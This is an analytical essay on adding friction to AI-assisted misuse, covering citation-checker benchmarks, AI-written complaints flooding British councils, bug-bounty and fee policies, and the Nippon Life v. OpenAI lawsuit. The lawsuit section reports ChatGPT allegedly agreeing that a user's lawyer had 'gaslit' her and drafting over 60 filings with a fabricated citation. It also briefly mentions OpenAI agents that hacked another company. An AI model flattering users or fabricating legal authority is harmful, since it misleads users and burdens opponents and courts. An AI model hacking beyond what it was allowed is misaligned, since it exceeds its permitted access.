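Each AI model received a passage and was asked to find the errors. Some had to answer directly, while others worked as agents that could search legal databases and the web.

| System | Share of errors found (recall) | Share of flags that were correct (precision) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, answering directly | 58.2% | 36.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5, as an agent | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% |
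| Gemini 2.5 Flash, as an agent | 66.9% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% |

The F1 score combines recall R and precision P as 2PR / (P + R), so a system scores well only if it finds most errors and raises few false alarms. GPT-5 found the most errors, but about six in ten of its flags were wrong. Claude Code's flags were usually right, but it missed more than a third of the errors. AI companies have since released stronger models, so current checkers probably do better.

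Accuracy also depends on the type of error. Every agent except one built on a very small model found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names. GPT-5 caught 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the false accounts of a ruling, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. Page numbers often appear only in paid databases.

False alarms would be more common in practice than the precision figures suggest, because about a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contained an error. In a brief with 20 citations, one of them fake, Claude Code would raise about one false alarm and GPT-5 about eight, according to a rough calculation from the published figures that treats each flag as one citation.

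A lawyer with a subscription to a legal database can resolve a false alarm in a few minutes, but a person without a lawyer may have no way to resolve it. The test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a large free database, could not find. Gemini flagged 66% of them as false and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A litigant who trusted such a flag might delete the best case in her argument. If the tool refused to produce the document until she fixed the problem, she might miss a deadline.

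Missed errors also do harm, because a litigant who sees a green tick has less reason to look further. A court might also treat the tick as evidence that the litigant made a reasonable inquiry, even though the tool checked very little.

A cautious design would block nothing and mainly check whether each case exists. Checkers are most reliable at this task, and it matches a legal standard that is strict about invented cases and more lenient about misread ones. The tool could sort citations into three groups, which are found, belongs to a different case, and could not find, and link to each case in the first group. The label "could not find" is more accurate than "fake" and makes the user's next step clearer.

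Better free case-law databases would also help. Liu and colleagues contrast the United States with Canada, where a free public website, CanLII, covers courts across the country. One Canadian tribunal could fairly say that checking whether a case exists takes only a simple search, but American litigants often cannot check a case that way.

Checks will probably remain useful as models improve, because a newer model can be less accurate than an older one. The same researchers gave eight successive ChatGPT models 92 requests for legal documents. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from about 25% in early models to 1.23% in a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. The newest of these models came out in late 2025, so the result does not contradict Charlotin's view that better tools explain the fall in court cases during 2026.

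The benchmark measures whether software can find errors, not whether people who have the software file fewer errors. Courts that accept documents online could test this by offering the check at upload to a random half of self-represented litigants, then comparing the citations in each group's final filings.

### Public bodies and the cost of reading

Friction in one AI tool doesn't help recipients whose correspondents use another. British public bodies have faced this problem in the past year. According to BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes*, lawyers who work for councils report that people who would once have sent a two-page complaint now often send about 20 pages, and some send 200. A caseworker for a Labour MP said AI wrote about half the emails her office receives. In Wales, Newport City Council describes a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints that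 is "only growing" (Thomas, 2026, *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*).

At two minutes a page, a two-page complaint takes four minutes to read and a 20-page one takes 40. The council also has to work out which points are real. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, mentions letters that cite foreign court decisions with no force in Britain, which staff still have to search for a genuine grievance. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* adds that these staff have received no extra budget.

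The evidence that complaints have become longer is stronger than the evidence that AI has made them much more numerous. Transport for London received a record 4,769 information requests in 2025–26, but that was only 5% above its previous peak. Complaints to the housing ombudsman in England rose much faster, from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 last year (Сизов (2026), in *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*). But since October 2022, Parliament's changes to the complaints process have let tenants take a case to the ombudsman without first going through an MP or councillor or waiting eight weeks, so some of the increase would have happened without chatbots.

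Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for the same pattern in 12 countries. They collected 84 surges in demand that officials or reputable outsiders had blamed on AI. In 90% of these cases the requests had become longer or more complicated, and in 60% there were more of them. In almost all cases, people used AI to write text and then submitted it by hand. Agents that find a government website, fill in the form and follow up on the request did not yet seem to play much part.

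The collection shows that officials in many places see the same problem, but it cannot show how much of each surge AI caused. It includes only surges that someone had already attributed to AI, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT.

Most of the people in these 84 cases were acting in good faith. The few exceptions included Brazilians who claimed disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, and organised groups that filed masses of information requests or challenges to other people's voter registrations. Any friction meant for those few also affects everyone else. Schmitz and colleagues point out that it deters poor people and those who struggle with technology more than others.

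Governments used friction in only 14 of the cases. Japanese officials, for instance, blocked some internet addresses from submitting comments to a public consultation. In 21 cases governments brought in AI tools, and Wiltshire Council in England is considering software that would summarise long emails and draft first replies. Such tools reduce the work of reading without deterring anyone. They would also remove part of the gain from misuse, because a person who wanted to waste the council's time would waste less of it.

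The right kind of friction depends on whether complaints are too long or too numerous. A word limit, like the page limits some courts set, would prevent a 200-page complaint, but a limit of one complaint a month would not. Some British bodies have introduced word limits or fixed templates. A form with fields for what happened, when, and what the person wants can also help someone who writes badly, provided there is a phone line for people who cannot use the form.

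### Prizes, deposits, caps and names

Another way to reduce unwanted submissions is to remove the reward. The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, paid people who reported genuine security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that the share of reports describing a real flaw fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Many of the rest sounded plausible but were nonsense produced by AI tools. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

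In April, after the payments ended, Stenberg wrote that the project was getting less AI nonsense but still a great many reports, a lot of them very good. Ending the payments probably drove away some people who were submitting guesses for money. But AI models also became much better at finding real flaws in those months, which would raise the number and quality of reports. Nobody can separate the two causes without a similar project that kept paying.

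A refundable deposit could keep the reward and still discourage guesses. Let r be the chance that a report is genuine, V the payment for a genuine one, and d a deposit that the sender loses if it is not. Ignoring the effort of writing it, sending the report pays when

r × V > (1 − r) × d.

If a project pays $500 for a correct report and keeps a $50 deposit for a wrong one, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected gain of $25 and an expected loss of $47.50. A careful report with a 60% chance has an expected gain of $300 and an expected loss of $20. The deposit stops the guess and barely affects the careful report, at least for people who have $50 to spare and trust the project to judge fairly.

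Open-source projects can also require proof of effort, such as a working demonstration of a reported flaw, or restrict who may contribute. Since February 2026, GitHub has let projects accept proposed code changes only from people they have already approved. This protects volunteers' time but makes it harder for newcomers to become known. As agents get better at producing working demonstrations, requiring one will stop being a test of human effort, although it will still screen out false reports.

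Caps burden occasional users less. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, limited each lead researcher to six applications a year. One had submitted more than 40 in a single round, and the agency suspected that AI tools made this possible. The cap affected almost nobody else, because very few researchers had ever submitted more than six in a year.

A cap per person works only if the receiver can tell people apart, which is one argument for banning anonymous requests. The Australian government's Freedom of Information Amendment Bill, introduced in September 2025, proposed to ban anonymous requests for government documents and to allow an application fee, except when people ask for information about themselves. Ministers said that automated and AI-generated requests were swamping agencies. The conservative Coalition and the Greens opposed the bill, which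 left it with little chance of passing the Senate.

Schmitz and colleagues (August 2026) mostly describe the fee as something Australia has considered. They once list it among the responses that appear effective, but give no figures for requests after a fee, so the Australian case is not evidence that fees work.

An older example is Ireland, which began charging €15 for requests to government departments for non-personal information in July 2003. Within a year, those requests fell by about 75%, according to the country's Information Commissioner. Chatbots weren't generating requests then, so the fee mostly deterred journalists, campaigners and ordinary citizens with real questions. Ireland abolished the fee in 2014.

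### What happened when employment tribunals charged fees

The clearest test of whether a fee deters weak claims more than strong ones took place in Britain's employment tribunals. Bringing a claim was free until July 2013, when the government began charging £390 in total for simple claims, such as unpaid wages, and £1,200 for most others, including unfair dismissal and discrimination. Claimants paid part at the start and the rest before the hearing. The government introduced the fees partly to discourage weak claims.

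Claims fell by 66–70% and stayed down. Compulsory conciliation, which began in 2014, may account for a little of that, but most of the fall came before it.

The proportion of claims that succeeded was lower after the fees were introduced than before, and the Supreme Court saw no sign that the fees had filtered out bad claims. Yet by the formula above, the fees should have deterred people with weak claims more. Tribunals could order an employer to repay a successful claimant's fee, so it should have worked somewhat like a deposit.

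There are several likely reasons. Claimants had to find the money at once, often just after losing a job, and a strong claim does not help someone who cannot find £1,200. Many employers never paid what tribunals ordered, so claimants could not count on getting the fee back. Some employers had less reason to settle good claims early, since they could wait to see whether the claimant would pay for a hearing. The size of the claim also mattered. Few people will pay £390 to recover £300 in wages, even if they are nearly certain to win.

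In July 2017 the Supreme Court struck down the fees in a case brought by the trade union Unison, holding that a fee is unlawful if it creates a real risk that people will be unable to get justice. The judges worked through the budgets of hypothetical households and found that some could pay only by giving up ordinary spending for months. They added that even an affordable fee may block access if it makes a small claim pointless. They also found that the higher fee discriminated indirectly against women, who were more likely to bring the claims it covered. Claims by individuals more than doubled within about a year of the ruling.

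A flat fee is therefore a poor response to AI misuse in courts and tribunals. It would stop many honest people from filing even one claim, while adding little to the costs of someone who files 200 documents in one case. A charge that started with, say, the eleventh document would instead fall on people who file many documents.

Even that would not affect everyone, because a fair system has to waive fees for people who cannot pay. A waiver lets a poor litigant who is abusing the process file for free again, as it did for Taiwo. A court would need to cap the number of documents that litigants with waivers can file, and allow more if a judge sees a reason.

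### Who would make AI companies add friction

Customers usually prefer tools with fewer interruptions, and the people harmed by misuse are not customers. AI companies therefore have little commercial reason to add friction to protect a landlord's employer or an opponent in court. Making the companies liable for harm would give them a reason, and would also shift damages from users who can't pay to companies that can.

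Hypothetical figures show how that could change a design decision. A thorough citation check costs $2 in computing per legal document. One document in 200 contains an invented case that costs the opponent $2,000 to deal with, and the check catches 60% of these. The check therefore saves opponents an average of $6 per document, more than it costs, so it is worthwhile for society. A user with only $400 to lose would save an average of $1.20 and would not pay $2 for the check. An AI company would save nothing unless it had to compensate the opponent, in which case it would save $6 and add the check.

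The same calculation should include false alarms. If each takes ten minutes and the user's time is worth $20 an hour, one false alarm per document costs the user about $3.30, and the check is still barely worth having. Eight would cost about $27, which is too much to justify the check. Making a company liable for harm to opponents does not make it account for this cost, because the user bears it. A liable company may therefore choose a checker that raises too many alarms, or refuse legal questions altogether.

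For the same reason, a negligence rule seems better than automatic liability for every bad document. A company would pay if it left out a cheap and reliable check, such as confirming that a cited case exists, but not if it ran the check and the user ignored the result. This would encourage companies to add useful friction without discouraging them from helping people who cannot afford a lawyer.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

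A federal court in Chicago is considering whether OpenAI can be liable for court filings that ChatGPT allegedly wrote. Graciela Dela Torre had sued the insurer Nippon Life Insurance Company of America over disability benefits and settled in January 2024, giving up all further claims. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen the case, and he told her it was over. According to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), the insurer alleges that she uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether her lawyer had "gaslit" her. The insurer says that ChatGPT agreed he had, that she dismissed her lawyers, and that more than 60 filings followed, all written by ChatGPT and including one fabricated citation.

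The insurer sued OpenAI without waiting to collect from Dela Torre. In its complaint of 4 March 2026, Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of inducing her to break the settlement, helping her abuse the legal process, and practising law without a licence. It seeks $300,000, which is roughly its legal costs, plus $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants the court to stop OpenAI from giving legal help to Dela Torre and from practising law in Illinois.

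The complaint alleges that Dela Torre, who has no legal training and reports injuries to her hands and elbows, could not have filed so much without ChatGPT. That may well be true, but relying on this kind of friction to limit litigation is uncomfortable, because the same injuries would have made it hard for her to pursue a good claim.

OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool rather than a person and that Dela Torre was entitled to use it. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) quotes the company as saying that whether her arguments were appropriate "is a question of her actions". Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) summarises OpenAI's position as being that the insurer should pursue the individuals who misuse ChatGPT. If those individuals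 cannot pay, the insurer still bears its losses.

The wording of the law is an obstacle to the licensing claim. The Illinois statute forbids a "person" to practise without a licence, and Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* explains that the judge would have to decide whether this covers a company acting through its software. A separate 1917 Illinois law forbids corporations to provide legal services. Kalish considers it the more obvious fit, but the insurer did not rely on it.

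The other two claims depend largely on what OpenAI knew and intended. OpenAI says that a program that predicts words can't knowingly induce anything. Nippon Life replies that the defendant is the company, which trained the model and monitors conversations. Nippon Life has also pointed the judge to a report in which OpenAI described its agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal when they hacked another company. Kalish thinks OpenAI contradicts itself by praising ChatGPT's legal help while denying that it can give legal advice. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because a law library can also help people go to court without intending anything about their cases.

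A claim about careless design would fit the problem better. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* draws a parallel with two verdicts against Meta in March 2026. The New Mexico verdict required Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety and endangering children. In California, a jury awarded $6 million after finding that Meta and YouTube had designed and run their platforms negligently. The California verdict is the closer parallel because it concerned design choices rather than any one user's words. But it involved harm to a user, whereas Nippon Life is an outsider whom a user harmed.

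The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and the two sides were disputing OpenAI's motion to dismiss. Even a victory for the insurer might produce little useful friction. An order against practising law in Illinois would push OpenAI to refuse legal questions there, which would cut off careful users along with Dela Torre. The complaint alleges that OpenAI changed its terms in October 2025 to forbid tailored legal advice. Such a rule adds no friction if the chatbot still drafts the motion. Before drafting a motion to reopen a settled case, the chatbot could ask the user whether she has signed a release, which would address what went wrong here more directly.

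### Tools without friction

Companies that add friction risk losing users, because someone who tires of confirmations can switch services or run a downloaded model. A law requiring the same checks of every large provider would remove this competitive disadvantage, but it would not affect a model already on someone's computer.

Friction in the tool is likely to keep working on uninformed and careless users after most deliberate misusers have switched to other tools. A scammer has a good reason to spend a day setting up a model without it, while a tenant who wants his deposit back will probably keep whatever settings came with the app on his phone.

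Friction at the receiving end, such as a council's word limit, applies equally to messages written by ChatGPT, a downloaded model or a person. But only organisations can set up forms, caps and deposits. The student whom a stalker targets, or the volunteer whom an agent attacks on a blog, can't do so. Email and social media companies would have to add the friction for them, for example by limiting how many messages a new account can send to someone who has never replied.
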